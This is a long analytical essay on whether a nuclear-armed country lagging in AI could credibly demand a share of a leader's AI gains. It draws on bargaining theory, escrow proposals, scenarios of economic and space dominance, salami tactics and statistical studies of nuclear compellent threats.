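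The rising country would happily promise 45 a year forever, and both countries would prefer that to war. But nothing would stop the rising country from cutting the payment to 20 once it became stronger. Fearon concludes that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears an attack. A laggard might likewise dread the terms it would have to accept from the leader, even if it faced no danger of invasion.

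In this example, the declining country prefers to fight only if its losses from war would be below 400. If a nuclear war meant losses of 1,000, fighting would leave it far worse off than accepting nothing forever, so the model gives little reason to expect a laggard to start a nuclear war deliberately over its future share. It gives more reason to expect the laggard to take risks, because fear of bad terms later lowers its estimate of life without a share from 150 towards 20. Fearon similarly argues that German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength made them more willing to risk a general war in 1914, but he doubts that this fear caused the war by itself.

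In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes a state that has to buy off a temporarily stronger adversary by promising it a stream of benefits. Once the state has grown stronger, it may want to break the promise, and it certainly will if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The adversary foresees this and uses its power to secure a better payoff while it still can.

In the case of AI, the laggard would be the temporarily strong party, because its missiles still work even though it has little economic power. The leader's economic growth alone does not take that strength away, and may even make the leader less likely to default. If the leader's income rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the payment stays at 50, the critical risk below which it would rather default falls from 5 percent to half a percent. If the payment is instead set at 5 percent of income, it grows to 500 and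 the critical risk stays at about 5 percent. The leader is therefore more likely to keep paying a fixed sum, although that sum shrinks relative to its income.

The danger for the laggard comes from anything that makes nuclear war less damaging to the leader. If missile defences or more accurate strikes on the laggard's launchers left the leader with 200 after a war instead of 10, the leader's critical risk for a payment of 50 would rise only from 5 to about 6 percent. It would be 10 percent if the leader kept 500, and 50 percent if it kept 900. Powell reached a similar conclusion in 2003 about American missile defences against a small nuclear state. He expected them to give the United States only slightly more freedom of action unless they were very good. Imperfect defences could even raise the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States, because the country would press harder in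 crises.

So a leader probably could not default safely just because it had become ten times richer or built a moderately effective shield. It would need near-immunity, and the laggard has to decide what to demand before it knows whether AI will provide that. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that if other states merely come to believe the leader will be able to break its commitments with few consequences, they may refuse deals they would otherwise have wanted.

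### Taking the share in a safer form

The laggard could demand payment early as a precaution, but most of the gains would come later. If the leader produces 30 units a year now and will produce 300 in ten years, a tenth of its output in that later year equals everything it produces today. It could not pay even that one year's share in advance without borrowing. In Fearon's model, too, handing over all of the first year's output was not enough to make up for the bad years that followed.

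The laggard could ask instead for assets that keep producing income, such as power stations and chips on its own territory. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to hand over some of the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A great power that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals gains of their own, and sometimes did, which gave them less reason to go to war.

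Like money, these assets could strengthen the laggard's next demand. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939, which was reluctant to give up some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. *War as a Commitment Problem* traces both this kind of conflict and preventive war to a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Here the concession would bring about the shift, which in preventive war happens by itself.

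If the laggard in AI has a stable position, a transfer of chips from the leader strengthens it and invites further demands. If the laggard is falling behind quickly, the same transfer may only slow its decline. A leader that is pulling away fast therefore has less to fear from sharing the sources of its power, and more reason to share them if the laggard might otherwise take desperate risks.

The size of each transfer also matters. Fearon mentions a result from his further work that such a concession leads to war only if even the smallest feasible transfer would sharply change the balance of power. If the two sides can adjust the balance in small steps, they should be able to avoid fighting. The leader can deliver chips a thousand at a time and watch what the laggard does with them. It cannot usefully hand over half the weights of its best model, so a demand for the model may be harder to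 settle than a demand for computing power.

The laggard could instead demand control rights, such as a vote on which systems the leader builds. Unlike money, a vote could let the laggard object before the leader acquires the means to ignore the laggard. But a vote works only while the leader obeys it, so it would be more useful if backed by a physical control, such as a data centre that cannot run a large training job unless officials from both countries enter a code. The leader could still build another data centre in secret, so the laggard would also need inspectors.

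### When the next threat becomes deterrent

Once the leader has started paying, stopping would alter the status quo. By Sechser's test, "do not stop paying us" is therefore a deterrent threat, although the original demand was compellent. This helps the laggard because it no longer has to explain why 50 is the right amount, the leader has already suffered the embarrassment of giving in, and the laggard's citizens have had time to regard the money as theirs.

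The laggard gains less than one might expect from relabeling its threat as deterrence instead of compellence. It would still have to act first, because the leader can stop a yearly payment by doing nothing. The money at stake is the same as before, so the leader's critical risk is unchanged.

The laggard is in a much better position if it holds the assets itself. If its share consists of chips in a data centre on its own soil, the leader would have to seize or bomb them to take them back. The laggard could wait for the leader to act, and its nuclear threat would be a defence of its own territory. The leader could still withhold replacement chips and software updates, which would cause the assets to lose value within a few years.

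A payment may also last because the recipient can do something unpleasant if it stops. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, studies states that accept concessions in return for not building nuclear weapons, an arrangement that governments have attempted many times. In his model two states bargain over an unlimited number of periods, and one of them can increase its power by paying to build. Three outcomes are possible, depending on the costs:

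- If the other state would credibly fight a preventive war, the potential builder holds back and gets no special payment.
- If building is too expensive to be worthwhile, it also holds back without payment.
- Between these extremes, the other state offers concessions at once that match the value of the weapons programme, and the potential builder accepts.

The deal holds because the recipient would start building nuclear weapons if the payments stopped. Suppose a weapons programme would cost the recipient 30 and then let it extract concessions worth 50. It would gain 20 by building, so it would accept any payment above 20 not to build. The other state would pay anything below 50 to avoid facing the weapons. Any payment between 20 and 50 splits the 30 saved by not building, and both states lose their part of that saving if the payments end.

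Spaniel's recipient relies on nuclear latency, the ability to build weapons fairly soon without yet having them. The laggard already has nuclear weapons, so it cannot offer not to build them. It would need some other costly programme that the leader wanted it to give up. It might offer not to expand its arsenal, or not to race to build dangerous AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that under an ambitious agreement China could at first halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. That arrangement has the same structure as Spaniel's bargain and does not require a threat to destroy a city.

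An idle AI programme would probably lose its value faster than the ability to enrich uranium. If a country stopped for three years while the leader continued, its restarting might no longer worry anyone. That would put it in Spaniel's second category, where building is too expensive to be worthwhile and the other state offers nothing. The lagging country would keep its leverage only if it continued some AI development or the leader slowed down too.

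### How the leader could bind itself

The leader might want to make its promise believable, since a frightened laggard is dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise to keep paying a share is a smaller commitment, but it faces many of the same problems.

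They describe two problems in particular. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and strong. The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. A yearly payment is exposed to both problems, since it would have to survive elections and perhaps decades of budgets under officials who had no part in the original bargain.

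Patell and Guest argue that spending money to show good faith would not work well. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the money too and wait. By the same reasoning, a leader that meant to default in year six would have good reason to pay promptly in years one to five. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends building a record of honouring commitments, which would presumably help a little. But a good record is weakest as evidence of what the leader will do once it is safe enough to stop paying, because the leader has never been in that position before.

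Making a promise public could make it harder for the leader to break, and a treaty ratified by Congress would be more binding than a speech. Patell and Guest doubt, however, that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so benefited the United States. Voters might be even less sympathetic to payments that the adversary had obtained by threatening American cities.

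Escrow looks more promising. The leader would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose the deposit if it broke the agreement. The deposit has to be worth more than the leader would save by defaulting. For a payment of 50 a year, with each year again worth nine-tenths of the one before, the saving is 500, or half the leader's annual income in the earlier example. If the payment is a percentage of income and the leader's income grows tenfold, the saving grows to 5,000, and the original deposit is no longer enough to deter default. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A fixed payment avoids much of this problem because the saving does not grow with the leader's income.

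They also point out that a leader would eventually get its deposit back and could default the next day. Their best solution is to put AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control, while American companies keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its commitment, and the deposit could last indefinitely. This arrangement would suit a share of AI gains rather well. The leader would keep most of the benefit of its chips, and the laggard could point to a penalty much more believable than nuclear war. The leader might try to take the chips back by force, but the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed.

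Some of Patell and Guest's technical proposals carry over less easily. They consider training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that the systems would refuse to help overpower them. No one yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, and another government would struggle to verify that no hidden system lacked the restriction. Even a perfect version would do little to protect a payment, because the leader could stop paying without using AI. Active shields, their term for weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, might reassure the laggard that it would survive but would not oblige the leader to pay it.

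Inspection would matter more for a share. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes an international body to verify agreements, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Its inspectors could check a share defined as a number of chips far more easily than one defined as a percentage of profits.

Patell and Guest think that restraint is very hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful if adversaries are unsure of this or expect to catch up later, because the commitment then has to hold only for a while. A promise to share AI gains is also easier to make credible if it has to hold only for a while. A laggard that expected to close the gap in five years could be satisfied with five years of payments and a deposit large enough to cover them, but one that expected never to catch up would need a kind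 of guarantee that no government has ever given another.

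## A leader that dominates without attacking

A laggard without such a guarantee would still have its missiles, which give the leader good reason not to attack. But a leader in AI might never want to attack. Peaceful dominance means gaining control over most of the world's output or decisions without armed attack. A leader might achieve it by outgrowing other countries, persuading their people, or advancing in steps too small to fight over. To stop this with a nuclear threat, the laggard would have to tell the leader what would trigger a launch. Both governments would recognise an invasion, but a year of fast economic growth contains few events that are as easy to recognise.

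### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025, Tom Davidson argues that a leader could come to produce over 99 percent of world output through growth alone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson expects AGI to change this because a country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising, and the larger economy would pull further ahead because it had more to reinvest.

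Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment, the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output. Suppose k is 0.04 and the leader starts with an output of 2 and the laggard with 1, so that at first they grow by 8 and 4 percent a year. After ten years the leader has 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10, and the laggard has 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67.

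| Years | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's output as a multiple of the laggard's | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 12 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 | 96% |
| 12.4 | 250 | 1.98 | 126 | 99% |

After ten years the laggard is two-thirds richer, but the leader has gone from twice its size to six times its size. By the time the leader produces 99 percent of the total, the laggard has nearly doubled its income and has never had a bad year. A laggard that wanted to threaten nuclear war would have to choose a moment in this table to do it, but the leader never does anything to it that resembles an attack. The lead grows most in the last five months, when the laggard would have little time to react.

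The equation breaks down soon afterwards, because it makes the leader's output infinite after twelve and a half years. Real growth would run into physical limits first, so Davidson's argument requires only that growth become very fast before reaching them. He also expresses the lead in years. If the leader's economy is 50 percent larger and both countries grow at 3 percent, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which would make the leader's economy 128 times as large. Davidson finds it plausible that output could eventually double within weeks, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

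One objection is that countries that trade freely tend to grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country acquired AGI at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. But Britain was also conquering an empire, so its rise is a poor precedent for peaceful dominance. Davidson adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

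No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other foreign inputs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept this, since an economy that doubled every few weeks would recover quickly. Because the leader could recover without trade, it might also negotiate trade terms that kept it ahead.

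Another worry is that a coalition would set a dangerous precedent by leaving other countries behind. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

Davidson finds it hardest to answer the objection that technology spreads. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies, and a rival can take a robot apart or distil a better AI model. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. The robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax what they produced. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid some of its companies'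 most profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any government would make that effort.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help. If AI sped up a country's research a hundredfold, foreign engineers who took its products apart would still work at human speed, and the designs they copied would be obsolete before they could build them. Spies would also learn less, because AI systems would do the research and few people would know any secrets.

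Davidson answered that other countries would have AI to help them copy. He accepted that a six-month lead during a burst of rapid AI progress might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected software improvements to run out eventually, after which other countries would have AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of factory building still to come.

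Their disagreement is therefore largely about how fast robots and factories can multiply. If they double every year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, a six-month head start gives the leader only about 1.4 times as many as a rival that starts with the same number. If they double every month, the leader has 64 times as many. Chinese models lag American ones by close to six months on average, so the result could depend more on how fast robots and factories are built than on whether the AI gap widens further.

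Kokotajlo's faster route would also be less peaceful. He expects a leader that foresaw a rival catching up to look for ways to slow it down, and he thinks a leader could hack a company like ASML if the company refused to cooperate. A laggard could reasonably treat sabotage of its laboratories as an attack, though it would first have to find out who was responsible. Kokotajlo also assumes that nobody attacks or blockades the leader, and Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, so neither shows that a leader could outgrow nuclear-armed rivals determined to stop it.

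On Davidson's slower route, the laggard could at least object when the leader decides to stop selling, because an export ban is an explicit act with a known date. Governments have gone to war over such decisions. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, about four months after Washington cut off its oil. But Japan's navy could not operate for long without oil, and the United States did not yet have nuclear weapons. A ban on AI exports would reduce the laggard's future growth but leave it most of what it already had.

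Such pressure can also defeat a threat without provoking a fight. Schelling recalled that French troops occupied part of northern Italy in 1945, and France announced it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Instead of trying to dislodge them, President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would receive no more until it withdrew, and this worked. If a leader's AI ran much of another country's banking and health care, the leader could apply similar pressure by ending the service.

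Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written together on AI and nuclear deterrence, doubt that a huge economy would let a leader dominate another nuclear power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over issues for which Russia would risk nuclear escalation. He thinks resolve matters more than wealth in these disputes. The United States failed to defeat even the Taliban, who had no nuclear weapons, despite its superior technology.

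This suggests that a leader could not simply give the laggard orders, but the laggard might still lose its place in the world. In a written exchange with Winter-Levy, Davidson argued that a leader could control nearly all the resources humanity will ever use while Russia and North Korea kept control of their own territory. Such a laggard would be sovereign but almost irrelevant, and its missiles would protect land that the leader did not need.

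### Claiming resources in space

Most of those resources would lie beyond Earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches this planet, so a country that could collect even a small part of the rest would have far more energy than every other country combined. Forethought treats expansion into space as a separate route to dominance, but it is unclear whether expansion would increase a leader's share. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if its rivals saw what was at stake.

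Space could, however, make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a leader produces 90 percent of world output when technology reaches its limits. Other countries will eventually catch up in technology because the leader has nothing left to discover. But if the leader has already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, the others will not have an equal share even with equal technology.

The laggard could draw a clearer line here than it could around economic growth. A rocket launch is visible, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to claim territory in space, though they disagree about whether it forbids mining. Threatening the rockets or mining machines would probably be more convincing than threatening the leader's cities. The laggard would also have to act early, because once many of the leader's factories were in space, a nuclear war on Earth would do the leader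 less damage, and it would have less reason to give way.

### Winning people over

A leader could also shape other countries' decisions by changing what people there believe. It might influence the public through chatbots that millions of people consult every day. If officials and executives relied on the leader's AI for advice, a slight bias in that advice could affect thousands of small decisions. After many conversations and some generous offers of access, an allied government might conclude that its future lay with the leader. Even an accurate account of how well people lived in the leader's country might be persuasive, so the AI would not have to lie.

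The results of this influence would look like ordinary politics. A parliament might vote to adopt the leader's rules for AI, or one of the laggard's allies might leave the alliance. The laggard would struggle to prove that the leader's AI had caused the vote, and it would find it even harder to persuade anyone that the vote justified a nuclear threat. Great powers have suffered larger political losses without using their nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did when it lost its allies and then broke up.

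Experiments have shown that AI can change political opinions in a single conversation. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. They measured participants' preferences on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of around 10 points among voters who favoured the other candidate. These effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements.

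Steering a foreign government would be much harder. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a foreign power would have to attract large numbers of voters and compete with everything else they heard. Many people could move a few points on a rating scale without changing their vote. The decisions that matter most to a nuclear power, such as whether to keep its arsenal, also rest with a few officials. However, the experiment measured the effect of one conversation with models weaker than those of late 2026, and nobody has measured the effect of years of daily conversation with a much better model.

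A laggard could partly protect itself by blocking foreign chatbots, as China does, but it could not block them in neutral countries or in allied countries that wanted to use them. If it tried to deter the leader from persuading people there, it would have to explain how the forbidden persuasion differed from advertising, diplomacy or having a popular product. It could more plausibly threaten retaliation for a specific operation, such as stealing and publishing its officials' messages, but nobody would expect it to retaliate for that with nuclear weapons.

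### Advancing by small steps

Schelling illustrated salami tactics with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades deeper and deeper until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Each of these steps is a sub-threshold move, one too small or too ambiguous to justify the threatened response. Schelling observed that most commitments leave room for such moves because nobody can fully define what would break them. For example, no government would start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border.

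*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without provoking a major war, defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis against a rival. A fait accompli is a deliberate change to the status quo made without the other side's consent, which forces that side to accept the change or risk a fight to reverse it. In Schelling's two-car analogy, the expanding state has already parked across the road, and the defender is the driver who would have to threaten a crash.

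A state that acts this way takes what it wants instead of waiting for a concession, so it needs others to believe its threats only when it tries to keep its gains afterwards. NSI (2018), an American research company, distinguishes the fait accompli from coercion on these grounds.

States have gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by making threats. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016. *Salami Tactics* reports that he found them about nine times as common as gains by coercive threat. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the best-known recent case. Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy but suffered only one casualty, according to the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*.

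These comparisons include only successful gains, so they do not show how often the method fails. Altman has since assembled data on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, summarising this work, reports that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars fought since 1945. A leader that relied on small steps could also misjudge what its rival would tolerate.

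Growth in computing power suits the method even better than land grabs do, because the leader can build everything on its own soil. Delaney points out that the United States could slowly add computing power and enlarge its training runs, so that China never saw a sudden change to react to. A leader that adds 6 percent a month will have about twice as much computing power after one year and 33 times as much after five, but no month will look very different from the one before.

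*Salami Tactics* identifies five conditions that make the method attractive, and growth in computing power meets most of them.

| Condition | How growth in computing power fits |
|---|---|
| The rival would pay a high price for retaliating. | It fits well if the leader has nuclear weapons of its own. |
| The rival is unlikely to reverse the change. | It mostly fits. The laggard could destroy a data centre, but the leader could keep copies of its models elsewhere and rebuild. |
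| Each step costs the expanding state little. | Chips are expensive, but they earn money, so the leader would probably buy them anyway. |
| The rival has little fear of further steps. | It fits poorly, because companies announce large building plans years in advance. |
| The expanding state expects further gains. | It fits well, because better AI helps the leader develop the next generation. |

The rival's fear of further steps matters because, in the model behind these conditions, the rival accepts a step if it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it could expect to save. Suppose the leader plans 60 monthly steps that each take 2 units of influence from the rival, and that the rival would lose 100 units by retaliating. The rival would not give up 100 units to undo a loss of 2. But the whole series would take 120 units, so if the rival knew the plan and was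 sure that retaliation would end it, it should retaliate in the first month. From the twelfth month onwards, retaliating would save it less than 100 units. The rival therefore has the most reason to retaliate early, when it has the least evidence of a plan.

The laggard might find a way to retaliate that does less harm to itself. *Salami Tactics* includes responses such as economic sanctions in its model. If the laggard lost only 10 units by imposing them, sanctions would be worthwhile for much longer, provided they worked. But a country that had fallen far behind might have little that the leader needed, in which case its sanctions would do little.

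How far a leader could advance in this way depends partly on whether each step improves its military position. Fearon models two states bargaining over resources that also affect their chances in a war. If a small transfer of resources greatly changes those chances, the weaker state gradually loses everything or almost everything. If it changes them less, the concessions lead to a stable division.

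If the laggard has a secure second-strike capability, falling behind in AI should have less effect on the military balance. The leader might then take most of the world's new wealth without threatening anything the laggard would use its nuclear missiles to defend.

### The case that a nuclear threat would not be believed

Growth, persuasion and small steps all leave the laggard without an obvious moment to carry out a threat. The argument that its threats would therefore lack credibility has four premises and a conclusion:

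1. The leader will believe a nuclear threat only if it thinks the laggard would rather carry it out than accept what the leader has done.
2. Carrying out the threat would probably bring nuclear retaliation, which would be catastrophic for the laggard.
3. The leader can achieve dominance through steps that each harm the laggard far less than a nuclear war would.
4. After each step, the laggard would therefore rather accept it than carry out the threat, and the leader knows this.

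Conclusion: the leader can achieve dominance without ever facing a nuclear threat that it believes.

The argument works if the laggard judges each step separately, must either accept it or fight a nuclear war, and is in no danger of losing anything it would fight such a war to keep. Each assumption can be challenged.

The laggard might refuse to say which step would be too much. Delaney notes that no one knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were certain that no country would shoot. Schelling thought that uncertainty could deter an opponent but could also lead it to misjudge the limit. A country that cannot defend every detail of a commitment may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably, much as a few booby traps placed at random can discourage trespassers. But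 he believed the Soviet Union had taken one small step after another in Cuba without realising how little more the United States would bear.

Small risks also add up. If each of 60 monthly steps carried a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war, the total risk would be about 6 percent. That might be enough to make a leader pay a modest share, but probably not to make it stop growing. If growth would take its income from 1,000 to 10,000 and a war would leave it with 10, its critical risk would be 90 percent, or 33 percent with logarithmic utility.

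The comparison with Russian jets also has limits. A pilot who enters NATO airspace has crossed a border, and NATO can respond by shooting down one aircraft. The laggard, by contrast, would be hinting that a data centre inside the leader's own borders might lead to nuclear war. The leader could believe that the laggard could surprise it and still doubt that it would do so over a data centre.

The laggard could instead begin with actions much smaller than a nuclear strike. Delaney expects that China would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show Washington where the limits lay and leave time to negotiate. China would then be taking small steps of its own, and the United States would have to decide which of them was worth a war.

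Recent events suggest that a nuclear power may tolerate serious conventional attacks. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes how Ukraine's security services hid drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases and used them to attack the bases in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A laggard might conclude that it could attack the leader's data centres with conventional weapons and survive. But the leader might conclude that a state which held back after an attack on its air bases would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over computing power abroad.

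Escalating by steps therefore makes the early threats easier to believe without doing much for the nuclear one, unless the confrontation turns into brinkmanship.

The third premise would fail if the laggard's decline threatened its survival. Winter-Levy writes that a nuclear power might escalate to protect its territorial integrity or the survival of its regime. Relative decline need not threaten either, since the laggard in Davidson's equation keeps getting richer. But Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests, and he expects China to doubt that a dominant United States would leave it alone.

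Economic growth could give the leader the means to act on such intentions. Suppose the leader in the equation spends 3 percent of its output on its armed forces. After ten years, that spending equals about 18 percent of the laggard's output, and after 12.4 years it is almost four times the laggard's output. The leader might then be able to afford sensors across the oceans and missile defences on an unprecedented scale. Even without an attack, the laggard could fear that its own missiles would soon be useless.

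This fear might give the laggard a more believable red line. It could announce that it would not tolerate more than a certain number of missile interceptors, or sensors in the waters where its submarines hide. According to 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that construction on this scale would be visible, giving other states time to respond. He was more worried that better AI might locate hidden weapons using intelligence the leader had already collected, because its rivals might not notice. Even visible construction could proceed gradually, with a few more interceptors each month. The two governments might also agree on a share of AI income while negotiating over the interceptors.

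The laggard would also have to decide when its decline had become dangerous. In the example, the leader's military spending overtakes the laggard's whole output only shortly after year twelve, and reaches almost four times that output a few months later. If the laggard waited for clear evidence of danger, it might have very little time to act. If it acted in year five, it would be threatening nuclear war when the most alarming sign was that the leader's economy was growing by 13 percent a year.

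## Statistical studies of compellent threats by nuclear states

Nuclear-armed states made about fifty compellent threats between 1945 and 2001, most without mentioning nuclear weapons. These states got what they demanded less often than states without nuclear weapons did. Scholars disagree about whether this means that nuclear weapons are of little use for compellence or only that researchers have counted the wrong threats.

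### What counts as a threat and as a success

The skeptics' case rests largely on Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which lists 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some were made by several states acting together, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of one challenger and one target. Each challenger demanded a material change and threatened force, either in words or by moving troops. Sechser excludes threats between countries already at war and those against rebel groups. He includes bluffs because a target often cannot recognise one at the time.

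In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met all of the demands and the challenger used no military force. Slightly more than 30 percent of the threats met this standard. Sechser's earlier article also counted threats where the target complied in full after some fighting. Under that definition, 87 of the 210 threats (41 percent) succeeded.

Sechser compares the 41 percent success rate of compellent threats with two studies of deterrent threats made to protect another country, which found success rates of 50 and 59 percent. Compellence looks harder on these figures, but he calls the conclusion tentative because governments make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

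### What the results can rule out

The table gives the main results from *Standoffs*. The first two rows are raw success rates, and the last two are estimates from a statistical model that controls for other differences between the threats.

| Comparison | Nuclear challenger | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats by nuclear states, against threats by other states | 20% | 32% |
| Threats by nuclear states to non-nuclear targets, against all other threats | 16% | 33% |
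| The first comparison, after controls | 29% | 41% |
| Non-nuclear targets only, after controls | 24% | 40% |

The model controls for the balance of conventional forces, the two countries' history of conflict, whether the demand concerned territory or leadership, and whether the challenger made a show of force. With these controls, chance could explain the twelve-point gap in the third row. Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no advantage for nuclear states when they counted warheads in different ways, accepted partial compliance as success, or dropped every case before 1945.

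Nuclear states were about as likely as other states to back their threats with a show of force, doing so in 78 percent of cases compared with 74 percent. Shows of force seem to matter a good deal. Half of the threats that included one succeeded on Sechser's looser measure, compared with one in eight of those that did not.

Only ten of the fifty or so threats by nuclear states succeeded. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, points out that three of the ten are the same event, because the United States, Britain and France all demanded in 1994 that Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo. The failures also count some events more than once. Downes and Glaser group the threats into 39 separate cases, and the ten successes come from seven of them, a success rate of about 18 percent.

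With so few cases, it is hard to show that nuclear weapons make no difference. Kyle Beardsley, a political scientist who has argued that they do help, raised this problem in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of the book. A standard statistical test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no effect. Unsurprising data may mean that there is no effect or that there are too few cases to detect one. Six more successes among the fifty nuclear threats would have closed the raw gap in success rates, so these figures could easily hide a modest benefit. A large benefit would be harder to miss. If nuclear weapons doubled a state's success rate from 32 to 64 percent, about 32 of the fifty threats should have worked, but only ten did.

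That reasoning assumes that nuclear and non-nuclear states made similar demands of similar targets, which Beardsley doubts. States that want to change a great deal, or that have struggled to get their way, may be more likely to build nuclear weapons. A state may also ask for more once it has them. If it used to demand a tenth and get it, and now demands a fifth and gets nothing, the data will show a failure even though the state could still have gotten a tenth.

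Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that nuclear states do not generally demand more. According to *Standoffs*, 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states, and nuclear states had no consistent advantage whether the stakes were large or small. They also argued that countries such as China built nuclear weapons mainly because they feared nuclear blackmail. This answers only part of the objection, since their measure of stakes counts a demand for an outpost the same as a demand for a province.

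Powerful states do badly in these data whether or not they have nuclear weapons. Sechser found that challengers that outspent their targets on armed forces succeeded 36 percent of the time, while the others succeeded 60 percent of the time. He suggests that a target has more reason to resist a strong challenger because the target's reputation is more at stake. Weak states may also make threats only when they care a great deal about the outcome. Either explanation would be mildly encouraging for a laggard poorer than the leader, and would mean that nuclear states have a low success rate partly because they tend to be strong.

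### Winning a crisis without compelling anyone

Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons do help. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) argued that a state is more likely to get its way if its opponent expects a crisis to be costly. They examined crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones, and that these crises were shorter. But Downes and Glaser note that the advantage disappeared or shrank when both sides had nuclear weapons, which a leader in AI would almost certainly have.

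*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examines 52 pairs of states in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons. Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional forces. Building on brinkmanship theory, he argues that the state with the larger arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war, which raises its critical risk, the highest risk of war it will accept before backing down. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, also covers 52 pairs and reports that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

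These results differ from Sechser and Fuhrmann's partly because a state can win a crisis without compelling anyone. The crisis studies use the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which covers confrontations that raised the danger of war. About 85 percent of these confrontations involved no coercive threat, according to *Standoffs*. For example, in 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had made no demand of the Soviet Union and won no concession from it.

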